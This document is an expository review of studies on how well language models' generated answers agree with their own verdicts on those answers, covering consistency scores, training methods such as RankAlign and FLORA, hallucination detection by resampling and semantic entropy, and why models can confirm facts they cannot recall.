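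The high acceptance rates are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because these tests share the simple score's flaw. The consistent answer to the questions about examples and properties is always "yes", so a model biased toward "yes" would appear consistent. This is true even when the model is asked for an invalid example, because the second prompt then asks whether the example is invalid. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from affirmation bias.

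Their main finding is that more consistent models reproduced more of a set of mistakes that clinicians had identified in medical conversations, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy on medical exam questions. A general tendency to endorse whatever is in the prompt might contribute to both the consistency and the mistakes. The comparison also included at most ten models, and individual models did not make the most mistakes on the concepts they applied most consistently. So the study doesn't establish that consistency causes errors, but it gives another reason not to treat consistency as evidence of truth.

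### Comparing probabilities instead of verdicts

All of these scores cover only the answers a model writes. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *RankAlign* that the generator and the verifier should agree about every candidate answer, including those the model would seldom produce. That broader agreement matters when a model judges text from other sources.

For each question and candidate answer, they calculate two scores:

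generator score = log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the answer's first token

verifier score = log [P(yes) / P(no)]

They then measure the correlation between the two scores, where 100 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. One task concerns categories, such as whether a poodle is a mammal. On this task, Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, had a correlation of 76 across all candidates, partly because correct answers tend to get high scores from both roles and incorrect ones low scores. Among correct answers alone, the correlation was 55. On trivia, where all the candidates were correct, it was only 19.

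For example, Gemma-2-2B answers yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". Conversely, it answers no when asked whether olives are fruit, even though "fruit" is its most probable continuation of a sentence about what kind of thing olives are.

The RankAlign training method takes two question-answer pairs and adjusts the model until the verifier assigns a higher probability of "yes" to the pair that the generator rates as more probable. This raised the correlation by 31.8 points on average. But on trivia, the share of correct answers that Gemma-2-2B accepted as a verifier fell from 64% to 40%, and as a generator it ranked correct answers much lower than before. The two Llama models in the study largely avoided this drop in ranking.

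This method can lower a verifier's confidence in a correct answer merely because the generator seldom produces it. When asked for an example of a noble gas, people say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", a synthetic element, though both are correct. A good verifier should accept both. The generator can't give both a high probability, because the probabilities of all possible answers, including the other five noble gases, must add up to 1. A low generation probability is therefore not evidence that the model would reject the answer as false.

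Different names for the same thing compete in the same way. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give an example in which GPT-3, asked for the most populous nation in North America, rated "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A." They corrected for this by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". On one set of science questions, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%, though on a few other tests it did worse than uncorrected probabilities.

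### Asking for a wrong answer as well

In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a correction from a model of an ideal agent. The agent is unsure which answers to a question are correct, so it assigns a probability to every possible answer key, which is a way of sorting all the candidate answers into correct and incorrect.

The verifier's probability that an answer is correct, p_V, is the total probability of the keys that list it as correct. To generate an answer, the agent draws one key at random according to the keys' probabilities and picks an answer that is correct under that key. When asked for a wrong answer, it draws a key in the same way and picks an answer that is incorrect under that key.

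Let p_G be the probability that the agent gives a particular answer when it should give a correct one, and p_G' the probability that it gives the same answer when it should give a wrong one. In the first case, the answer is available only if it is correct under the key that the agent draws, which happens with probability p_V. Let *a* be the average probability that the agent then picks it over the other correct answers. In the second case, the answer must be incorrect under the key, which happens with probability 1 − p_V, and *b* is the average probability that the agent then picks it. This gives two equations:

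p_G = p_V × a

p_G' = (1 − p_V) × b

Dividing the first by the second and rearranging gives the main result:

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G') × r, where r = b / a

The left side is the verifier's odds that the answer is correct. A common word is a more likely response to either request, so its frequency raises both p_G and p_G' and largely cancels out. The following invented numbers show the effect when r is 1.

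| Answer to "Name a noble gas" | p_G | p_G' | Verifier's odds that it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.60 | 0.006 | 100 to 1 |
| Oganesson | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 100 to 1 |
| Nitrogen | 0.002 | 0.2 | 1 to 100 |

The agent is 300 times as likely to name helium as it is to name oganesson, yet it is 99% confident that each is a noble gas. It is equally likely to name nitrogen and oganesson, but it would reject nitrogen. Generation probability alone therefore cannot distinguish oganesson from nitrogen.

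*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a similar correction without this derivation. It compared an answer's probability after the prompt "Answer:" with its probability after "Incorrect Answer:". Apart from a rescaling, its starting score for a correct answer is p_G / (p_G + p_G'), which is what the relation gives for p_V when r is 1.

### What the relation assumes

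It is hard to measure r because r depends on averages over all possible answer keys. In the 2026 study, Rodriguez and colleagues treat it as 1 because an answer's frequency should affect *a* and *b* about equally.

This is doubtful for questions with a single correct answer. Suppose an agent knows only that someone's birthday falls on one of 365 equally likely dates. It will name any particular date with probability 1/365, whether it is trying to be right or wrong, so p_G / p_G' is 1. If r were also 1, the verifier would give every date even odds of being correct. The correct odds are 1 to 364, so r is 1/364.

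Because r is the same for every date, it shifts all the log-odds for a question by the same amount, so the error changes neither their ranking nor their correlation with the generator's scores. The correction goes wrong when r differs between answers to the same question, for example when a word is common in correct answers but people rarely offer it as a wrong answer.

The relation also requires that every answer be either correct or incorrect and that the verifier never be completely certain. Most importantly, the model's responses to all three prompts must be based on the same probabilities over answer keys. Real language models may not have one coherent set of probabilities, and even if they do, the prompts might not elicit it.

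The request for a wrong answer is probably the least reliable of the three, because post-training seldom focuses on such requests. The tendency to repeat an answer when the question is negated would distort p_G' most for the answers a model gives most often. If a model often said "helium" when asked to name something other than a noble gas, p_G' might be 0.30 instead of 0.006. The estimated odds for helium would fall from 100 to 1 to 2 to 1, although the model might still judge helium the same way.

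### Training with the corrected score

FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment) is a training method based on this relation. It trains the generator to follow the verifier, the reverse of RankAlign. Given two answers to the same question, it trains the model so that the one the verifier scores higher also gets the higher value of log p_G − log p_G'. A variant that needs less computation replaces p_G' with the probability of the text without any question. Both variants also learn from labelled correct and incorrect answers, so their results don't isolate the effect of consistency training.

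Rodriguez and colleagues tested FLORA with two Gemma models and one Qwen model on three tasks:

- **Following instructions.** The answer has to meet explicit requirements, such as a minimum length.
- **Programming.** The answer has to complete a Python function so that it passes every test.
- **Categories.** The answer has to complete a sentence such as "An example of a fruit is a".

Even without training, the correction removed part of the apparent gap. On instruction following, ranking answers by the untrained Gemma-2-9b's raw generation probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.575, little better than chance. Subtracting the log-probability of the text alone raised the AUROC to 0.810 and the correlation with the verifier from 16 to 44. On programming, the same correction lowered the correlation from 34 to 22, but the correction based on wrong answers raised it to 39.

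One prompt is a request for an email about uncomfortable boots with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. A short email with too few placeholders can have a higher generation probability than a longer one that follows the instruction, partly because a text's probability falls as it gets longer. For this prompt, the correlation between the generator and the verifier was −0.24 with raw probabilities, 0.64 with the correction and 0.75 after training.

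FLORA's largest gains over the next-best method were 27 points in correlation and 7.3 points in generator AUROC. On programming with Gemma-4-31b, its AUROC was 0.942, against 0.869 for RankAlign, and its correlation was 76, against 49 for Li and colleagues' fine-tuning method. On instruction following with Gemma-2-9b, the correlation rose from 36 to 63. The verifier's accuracy improved on both tasks and fell by at most 2.5 points on categories, so FLORA did not achieve agreement by making the verifier much less accurate.

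Other results were weaker. On categories, FLORA and RankAlign performed about equally well. On programming with Qwen-3.5-9B, ordinary fine-tuning on labelled answers ranked solutions better than FLORA did, with an AUROC of 0.941 against 0.889.

The best results also come from different variants of FLORA. On instruction following with Gemma-2-9b, the variant that needs less compute did best. The variant that uses requests for wrong answers follows the theory more closely, but its AUROC was 0.608, well below the untrained model's 0.782. That test used only 20 prompts. The experiments therefore support correcting for frequency in general more than they support this particular formula.

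All these scores measure how a model ranks a fixed set of candidate answers, many of them written by other models. The study does not show that the answer a user would receive becomes more accurate.

### Which mismatches are contradictions?

A model really contradicts itself when no single set of beliefs could produce both its answer and its verdict on that answer. ChatGPT's replies about 7+8 are a good candidate. The sum has only one correct answer, so if the model almost always gives 15, it would have to accept 15 as correct to be coherent.

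The olives example is less certain. Gemma-2-2B may favour "fruit" partly because it is a common word. Asking the model for something that olives are *not* would help settle this. If "fruit" is very likely after the original request and very unlikely after the negated one, but the verifier's answer is still no, the model is contradicting itself. The poodle example is not a contradiction, because "mammal" competes with "dog" and other correct continuations.

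Such competition matters mainly when researchers compare probabilities. It has little effect on the 60% to 79% consistency rates from 2023, which count only answers that the models wrote. The mismatches in those rates include failures to carry out the request and failures of skill. In an example of the latter from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognized that it did not. The model's explanation and verdict agree, but it failed to apply the rhyme scheme when writing.

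Rejecting a guess doesn't necessarily contradict it. Someone who knows nothing about a person's birthday can guess "3 July" and then consistently say that date is probably wrong, because it has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When a model invents a birthday and later rejects it, its answers may be consistent in the same way, though it was still wrong to present the guess as a fact.

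## When do models fail to notice their own errors?

In experiments from 2024, models asked to pick the best of their own answers usually did little or no better than a random pick. Errors that a model repeats every time are especially hard to catch, because they look like knowledge whether researchers compare several of the model's answers or ask it to judge one. The verifier had a different task in the snowballing study, which found rejection rates of up to 97%, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

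### Choosing among a model's own answers

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on school maths problems, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended instructions. Each model answered each question several times, with some randomness. The score of one answer, picked at random, measured generation. The researchers then showed the model all its answers and asked it to choose the best one. The score of that answer measured verification. Both scores come from the same set of answers, so any difference between them is due to the choice.

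The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models, first for the random pick and then for the model's choice.

| Model | Maths | Trivia | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.0 → 46.2 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 28.9 → 29.4 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
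| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |

In 54 of 56 comparisons, choosing brought no statistically significant improvement. The exceptions were LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on trivia, which gained only two or three points. Putting more worked examples in the prompt, or adding reasoning to the examples, made little difference. The strongest models did gain slightly on nearly every task.

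A small gain from choosing among a model's answers does not necessarily mean the model has poor judgement, because choosing can help only when the answers to a question include both right and wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions several times each. On 70 questions all its answers are right, on 20 they are all wrong, and on the other 10 half are right. Picking at random would get 75 questions right on average, and choosing perfectly would get 80. A model that scores 76 has chosen correctly on six of the ten questions where its choice mattered. Jiang and colleagues deliberately sampled highly probable answers, which may have left few questions with both right and wrong answers.

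This argument cannot explain why some scores fell, since choosing at random would have kept them level. Invalid replies may explain part of the drop, because they received the score of the worst answer in the set. But they usually made up less than 5% of replies, so some of the weaker models also chose worse than at random.

### Writing a text and answering questions about it

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, with tasks such as continuing a dialogue or summarizing an article. The models and people wrote responses, which crowd workers rated, and also answered a multiple-choice version of each task. At least one model beat people at writing but did worse at multiple choice on 10 of the datasets, and both models did so on 7.

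In a second experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions about texts they had just written, after people had confirmed that the texts were correct. The models often made mistakes, and people answered the same questions more accurately. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

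A model can write a good text and still misread it, but the study does not directly test whether models recognize their own false statements. The first experiment mostly used options that the models had not written, and the second used texts without errors. The "paradox" requires only that a model verify less well than a person who writes equally well, not that it verify less well than it generates.

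### A poor generator that was the best verifier

The model that states the most falsehoods isn't always the worst at spotting them, which suggests that generating and verifying are separate abilities. Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) found this with FLAN-T5, a model with 11 billion weights, in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*. They had four models write short paragraphs about Wikipedia topics and asked people to check each sentence. Only 10.2% of FLAN-T5's sentences were factual, the lowest share of the four, compared with 37.4% for GPT-3.5, the highest.

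Models then judged three sets of claims, with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with the passages and then without them.

| Verifier | Claims based on Wikipedia articles | Claims based on search queries | Claims from a game in which players try to fool each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 93.8 / 74.4 | 85.5 / 56.0 | 82.0 / 59.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.7 / 73.8 | 81.7 / 65.6 | 77.5 / 57.3 |
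| ChatGPT | 92.8 / 82.0 | 87.3 / 73.1 | 79.1 / 66.7 |

With the passages, FLAN-T5 was the most accurate on two of the three sets. Without them, ChatGPT was the most accurate on all three, but its 73.1% on the second set was only slightly above the 70.6% a verifier would get by accepting every claim.

FLAN-T5 was therefore good at comparing a claim with a text, which a model can do without having stored the fact. Verifying a claim from memory also requires relevant facts in the weights, as does generating one. A model's error rate when generating text is thus a poor guide to how well it verifies claims when it has evidence, and a model that verifies claims well with evidence may still fail to recognize falsehoods from memory.

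FLAN models were also exceptions in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, where FLAN-T5 gained 5.8 points on trivia and 6.0 on misconceptions by choosing among its own answers. In pretraining, this model learned to fill gaps in text, whereas most current models learn to predict the next token. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-token training may favour generation over verification. But the models also differ in their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training objective.

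### Comparing repeated answers

Researchers can also look for errors by asking the original question several times and comparing the answers, rather than asking the model to judge them. The answers should agree if the model has stored the fact and vary if it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* illustrates the idea with four answers about where the Eiffel Tower is. Three place it in Paris, in different words, and one places it in Rome.

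*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence by how far other answers to the same prompt fail to support it. In the most accurate version, a language model decides whether each other answer supports the sentence. If one of four answers were "Rome" and the rest were "Paris", "Rome" would score 1 because none of the other three supports it. Each "Paris" would score 1/3 because one of the other three disagrees.

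SelfCheckGPT was tested on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, each compared with 20 further passages on the same topic. About 73% of the sentences in the 238 passages contained errors. The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the share of flagged sentences that are actually false, averaged over different cut-offs. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4%, compared with 87.5% for the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities and 73.0% for random flagging.

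Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, score the question instead of the individual sentence. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculate how widely the answers spread over the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. In the full version, the model's probabilities for the answers determine these shares. With three answers for Paris and one for Rome, H = −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.81 bits. If four different wordings counted as separate answers, H would be 2 bits, even if all four said Paris.

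| Where the four answers place the Eiffel Tower | Semantic entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Paris, Rome, London, Berlin | 2 |
| Paris, Paris, Paris, Rome | 0.81 |
| Paris, Paris, Paris, Paris | 0 |
| Rome, Rome, Rome, Rome | 0 |

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy based on wording, and 0.698 for P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller in more capable models.

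The method's results also depend on how finely it groups answers. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a correct one.

### Errors that a model repeats

In the last two rows of the table, the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Resampling measures only how much the answers vary, so it cannot distinguish a false answer that the model gives consistently from a true one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They use the word "confabulation" only for errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, whereas Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that persist.

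Asking the model to judge its own answer can fail for a related reason. If the training text often repeats a misconception, the model may favour it both when answering the question and when judging the answer. Showing the model its other answers makes its judgement worse if they all repeat the same mistake. Questioning has one advantage over resampling, because a new question can bring up facts that conflict with the claim, as with Augustus's beard.

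*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that all four types of detection method it evaluated had difficulty detecting errors that a model repeated across samples. Errors that varied became much rarer as models grew, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became more common. A larger model may therefore make fewer errors, but a greater share of them may go undetected. Different models often repeat different errors, so the researchers added signals from a second model's internal activations, which improved detection considerably.

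A model can get a question wrong every time and still give different wrong answers, such as a new made-up birthday on each attempt. Resampling can easily catch these errors. This may help explain a result from Kim and colleagues, who tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The detectors missed 34.2% of errors on questions that the models got wrong in every wording, and a similar share, 35.6%, on questions that the models sometimes got right.

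When Kim and colleagues also allowed "I don't know" as an answer while sorting the questions, the share of wrongly answered questions on which a model was always wrong and never expressed doubt fell from 36% to 4%, because the option removed cases in which the models would admit uncertainty. The detectors missed 50.4% of the remaining errors, though this rate varied widely between detectors. Even such confident errors do not prove that a model lacks the required knowledge, since Simhi and colleagues found that models sometimes err despite having it.

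### Detection rates in 2026

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models, each with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Self-evaluation, in which a model rates its confidence in each of its claims, did best, with a pooled AUROC of 0.688. Self-consistency, which compares five answers to the same question, reached 0.638.

Which of these two methods ranks higher depends on how the results are weighted. When Cherif gave every combination of model and subject equal weight, self-consistency scored higher, 0.686 to 0.627. Part of its lead came from a score of 0.932 in a subject with only five wrong answers.

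In this test, semantic entropy tended to rank wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones. The small models' answers varied less when they were wrong, because they tended to converge on a common misconception. Cherif reversed the scores before comparing the methods, which a user without an answer key would not have known to do.

Larger models detect errors better, at least in text by other models. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-6-sol. Its balanced accuracy was about 82%, both for claims that contradict known facts and for fabricated ones. The researchers asked for a verdict without an explanation, so the model might do better if it could write out its reasoning. But the texts came from older models, including ChatGPT and Llama, and some contained errors that GPT-4o had inserted on purpose. A model may have more trouble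 detecting its own errors.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) includes a small direct test of whether models recognize their own errors. A human annotator labelled 300 answers from each of three models as factually correct or not. Language models then judged the same answers by comparing them with reference answers. Llama-3-8B missed 85 of its own 134 false answers, and Gemma-2-9B missed 38 of its 114.

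Neither Llama-3-8B nor Gemma-2-9B was clearly more lenient towards its own false answers than towards other models'. Llama-3-8B missed 63% of its own, 51% of Gemma-2-9B's and 76% of Mistral-7B's, while Gemma-2-9B missed 33% of its own, 28% of Llama-3-8B's and 40% of Mistral-7B's (percentages calculated from the published counts). These misses seem to reflect generally weak verification. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current leading models.

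### What distorts the scores

Models look better at spotting wrong answers when those answers are implausible. Jiang and colleagues replaced models' wrong trivia answers with correct answers to unrelated questions, so that a question about a person might have a city among its options. The models were then far better at choosing the right answer than at generating it. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the alternatives were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. A model's ordinary errors are usually plausible, so tests with absurd options overstate how many it would catch.

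A verifier with affirmation bias can score well on true claims while missing false ones. When Guan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge sentences from model-written paragraphs using retrieved evidence, it accepted 95.5% of the factual sentences. The published precision implies that it rejected only about 43% of the others, so its affirmation bias, the difference between these two rates, was roughly 53 percentage points. FLAN-T5 accepted 71.6% of the factual sentences and rejected about 92% of the others, a bias of about −20 points.

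Models with the same balanced accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Liu and colleagues also tested Perplexity Decider, a model that chooses between fixed verdicts instead of writing text. It had the same balanced accuracy as gpt-6-sol, 82.7%, at detecting claims that a source document did not support. But Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the bad responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the good ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

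A verifier may also accept what the prompt asserts, as Gemini and DeepSeek did with the invented film scenes. Text presented as evidence can have a similar effect. When Guan and colleagues gave verifiers a false passage that supported the wrong verdict, ChatGPT's accuracy on the claims based on Wikipedia articles fell from 82.0% without evidence to 24.0%, and FLAN-T5's fell from 74.4% to 9.4%. The prompt told the models to use the evidence, so this is not purely a failure of judgement. Still, a test with a misleading prompt can underestimate what a model would reject given a neutral prompt.

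Finally, the labels that determine which answers count as false may be wrong. Benchmarks often label answers automatically by comparing them with a short reference answer. Suppose the reference answer to a question about the home of fado music is "Portugal". If a model's answer also correctly mentions Lisbon, a strict labeller will mark it as a hallucination because the reference doesn't support that detail.

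Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the prompt's wording affects a model's judgments. When GPT-5.4 was asked whether the reference supported the answer, its judgments differed from the human labels on 385 of 900 answers. In 381 of those cases, it had marked a correct answer as false. When it was asked whether the answer was factually correct, disagreements fell to 123. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, with 127 disagreements under the first prompt and 112 under the second.

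Labels that mark true answers as false can make even a perfect verifier look mediocre. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are true, but the labels mark 20 of these as false. A verifier that judges every answer correctly will accept all 40 answers labelled true but reject only 40 of the 60 labelled false, so its measured balanced accuracy will be 83%. If long answers are mislabelled as false more often, a detector that simply flags long answers will also score better than it should.

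Valjakka and colleagues point out that Farquhar and colleagues used a related rule for sentence-length answers, in which GPT-4 decided whether an answer meant the same as the reference. Farquhar and colleagues compared their automatic labels with human judgements, but the AUROC of 0.790 still depends on that rule.

### Why some studies find detection and others do not

Models were best at noticing errors when checking an answer was easier than finding it, as with the false factors in the snowballing study. To choose among several worked solutions to a maths problem, however, a model may have to solve the problem again. Retrieved evidence can make factual claims easier to check, because the model can compare the claim with the evidence instead of relying on memory.

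When a model has no outside evidence to check against, its ability to detect an error depends largely on whether the error conflicts with something else it produces. Studies of fabricated references therefore give detectors an easier target than studies of common misconceptions, because an invented list of authors often conflicts with the model's other output, while a widespread misconception may not.

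Whether a model notices an error also depends on how it is questioned. Cross-examining ChatGPT caught far more of its errors than asking whether it was sure, and asking a neutral question in a fresh context reduces the pressure to agree with a user or with an earlier answer.

Part of the conflict comes from how the studies measured detection. The snowballing study did not include true claims as a control, which could make detection look better than it was. Jiang and colleagues' design could make it look worse, because choosing well raises a model's score only when the answers differ in quality. The studies also used different models and questions, so it is impossible to tell from their results how much each of these conditions contributes.

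## Why can a model check a fact that it cannot produce?

A question that contains the answer demands less of a model than one that leaves it out. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts, the models could confirm the facts before they could state them, and they kept that ability longer during further training. The study also reports a gap in commercial models, but its average size is about what guessing alone would produce.

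### Recognition and recall

To produce a name, a model has to get every token right. If a name is four tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 80%, it will produce the whole name only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). To check the name, it only has to decide between yes and no, and the question supplies the name that the model would otherwise have to retrieve.

Human memory has a similar asymmetry, and many psychologists attribute recognition and recall to related but partly distinct processes. In statistics, too, it is generally easier to learn the boundary between two classes than to learn the full distribution of the data. (Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem that links a model's generation errors to its errors in classifying statements.)

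### Teaching models invented facts

Finding out how often a particular fact appeared in a commercial model's training data is nearly impossible, so Davidson and colleagues invented 25 facts in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias). One invented fact is that a remedy called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact, which gave 1,500 training sentences. They then trained two open models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences, one with 3 to 4 billion weights and one with 11 to 14 billion.

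After every pass through the sentences, the researchers asked each model to name the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari and, separately, to judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure. The training text consisted only of statements, so both kinds of question were new. To limit the effect of affirmation bias, they phrased each judgment question in two ways, asking whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

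Verification improved before generation in all eight models and in nearly every category. For a time, a model could verify the facts well above chance while its generation accuracy was still near zero. More training usually closed the gap, and larger models closed it sooner, but the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap when training ended.

The researchers also checked whether the models had started to associate Hoibalbali with diseases in general, for instance by asking whether it cures malaria. Accuracy on these questions hardly changed. But a model can reject this claim using what it has already learned about malaria. Rejecting a second invented remedy for Blue Striped Axzazari would be harder, and the researchers describe no such test for newly learned facts. The result shows that models learn to accept a true pairing early, but provides less evidence about how precisely they can tell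 it from a close alternative.

### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

Part of the delay in generation may come from the form of the question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy was trained on facts about capitals written only as statements, and the other on the same facts in five forms, including questions and dialogue. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on facts about new, fictional capitals, written only as statements.

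Both copies could then complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form that appeared in neither copy's training, the first copy got 0.0% right and the second 97.7%. Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts did not help, but changing the end of the prompt did. In a version of the experiment with five kinds of facts, ending the list prompt with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%.

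The practice in the first stage did not need to be accurate. A copy that had practised with the wrong capital for every country later got 63.9% of the new capitals right in the list form. Practising a form of request apparently teaches a model how to retrieve facts in general, separately from the facts themselves.

This cannot fully explain why verification came first in the experiment by Davidson and colleagues. Their models had already been trained to answer questions, and the verification questions were as new to them as the generation questions. But a verification question contains both Hoibalbali and Blue Striped Axzazari, as the training sentences did, so it may resemble those sentences more closely than a generation question does. Testing yes-or-no questions would have helped to settle this, but Jang and colleagues did not do so.

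### Why the training loss does not reveal the gap

Developers follow a model's progress in training mainly through its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the training text:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next. Suppose the invented name were a single token, and its probability after "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is" rose from 0.1% to 10% and then to 60%. Its contribution to the loss, using natural logarithms, would fall from 6.9 to 2.3 and then to 0.5. Most of that fall would happen while the model still usually gave a different answer.

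The formula also has no term for the answer to a yes-or-no question. The loss would be the same whether or not the first rise in probability was enough for the model to recognize the name. In the experiment, the loss could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed. A developer who wants to know whether a model can state a fact, or confirm it, has to test each ability directly.

### What survives later training

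Next, the researchers continued training the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. The models' accuracy at generating the invented facts collapsed. Their accuracy at verifying those facts fell more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts. The loss on the original sentences rose as generation collapsed and kept rising after verification had stabilized.

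There is other evidence that the ability to state facts is fragile. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that training a model on new individuals quickly damaged its performance on those it had learned about in pretraining, and that the model learned the new facts more slowly than it lost the old ones.

A model that can no longer state a fact may still give it a higher probability than it did before learning it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, one after another. When each lesson just repeated a statement, the model answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly after the last lesson, compared with 46% when each lesson used 24 varied examples. In 54 cases from the repeated lessons, the model failed every question about a fact but typically kept 69%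 of the increase in log-probability that the lesson had given to a sentence stating that fact. About two thirds of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact taught later, so newer facts seem to have displaced older ones in the answers without fully removing them from the weights.

A trace of this kind could explain why a model can still verify a fact that it cannot produce, but the evidence is indirect. O'Neill and colleagues point out that they measured the probability of only one sentence per fact and did not show that the forgotten answers could be recovered.

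Some apparent losses of knowledge are also just changes in how a model writes. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions and then tested it on general trivia. Its score on open questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its score on multiple-choice questions about the same facts barely changed. But of 300 newly failed answers they examined, 77.3% were too long or in the wrong format for a scoring rule that required an exact match. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300.

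This problem is less likely to explain the results for the invented facts, because there an answer counted as correct if it contained the right name. A language model that graded the same answers by meaning gave similar scores.

### When a fact changes

In the third phase, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and resumed training. The models soon generated only the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they still accepted the old one as well as the new one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

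Nothing in the training text indicated that the old answer had become false, so the models had no basis for rejecting it. Real updates often omit this too. For example, an article that names a company's new chief executive may not mention the previous one. Accepting both answers is a mistake when a question has only one current answer, such as who holds an office, but some questions have more than one, since a disease can have two cures.

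Models are also worse at verifying a fact than producing it when researchers edit the fact directly into the weights instead of training on new sentences. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models usually gave the new answer when that answer was the expected output, but did much worse when asked whether a statement of the edited fact was true or false. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests a reason. Common editing methods suppress retrieval of the old fact but leave it stored. A single mask that switches off a small part of the edit reversed more than 70% of edits that the researchers had not used to find the mask.

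When generating answers, models do not always switch to new information as cleanly as they did with the invented facts. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) found that some answers kept outdated guidance and others mixed it with the new. Whether the old guidance persisted depended on the type of revision, and models may have more trouble incorporating changes to an existing recommendation than entirely new guidance.

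The three phases used short facts that require no chain of reasoning, and the training sentences stated them far more densely than ordinary text does. The researchers also added the facts after pretraining, when the models already had general language skills. A model may learn a fact differently when the fact appears just a few times among trillions of tokens.

### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

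Davidson and colleagues could not control the training of commercial models, so they looked for facts that the web covers to different degrees. They tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families on three kinds of events from 2002 to 2024:

- **Stock prices.** The closing value of the S&P 500 index on 100 dates per year. False values differed from the true ones by up to 2%.
- **Basketball.** The final scores of 50 NBA games per year. False scores were off by 1 to 10 points.
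- **Lottery.** The winning Mega Millions numbers in 40 draws per year. False versions changed two of the five main numbers.

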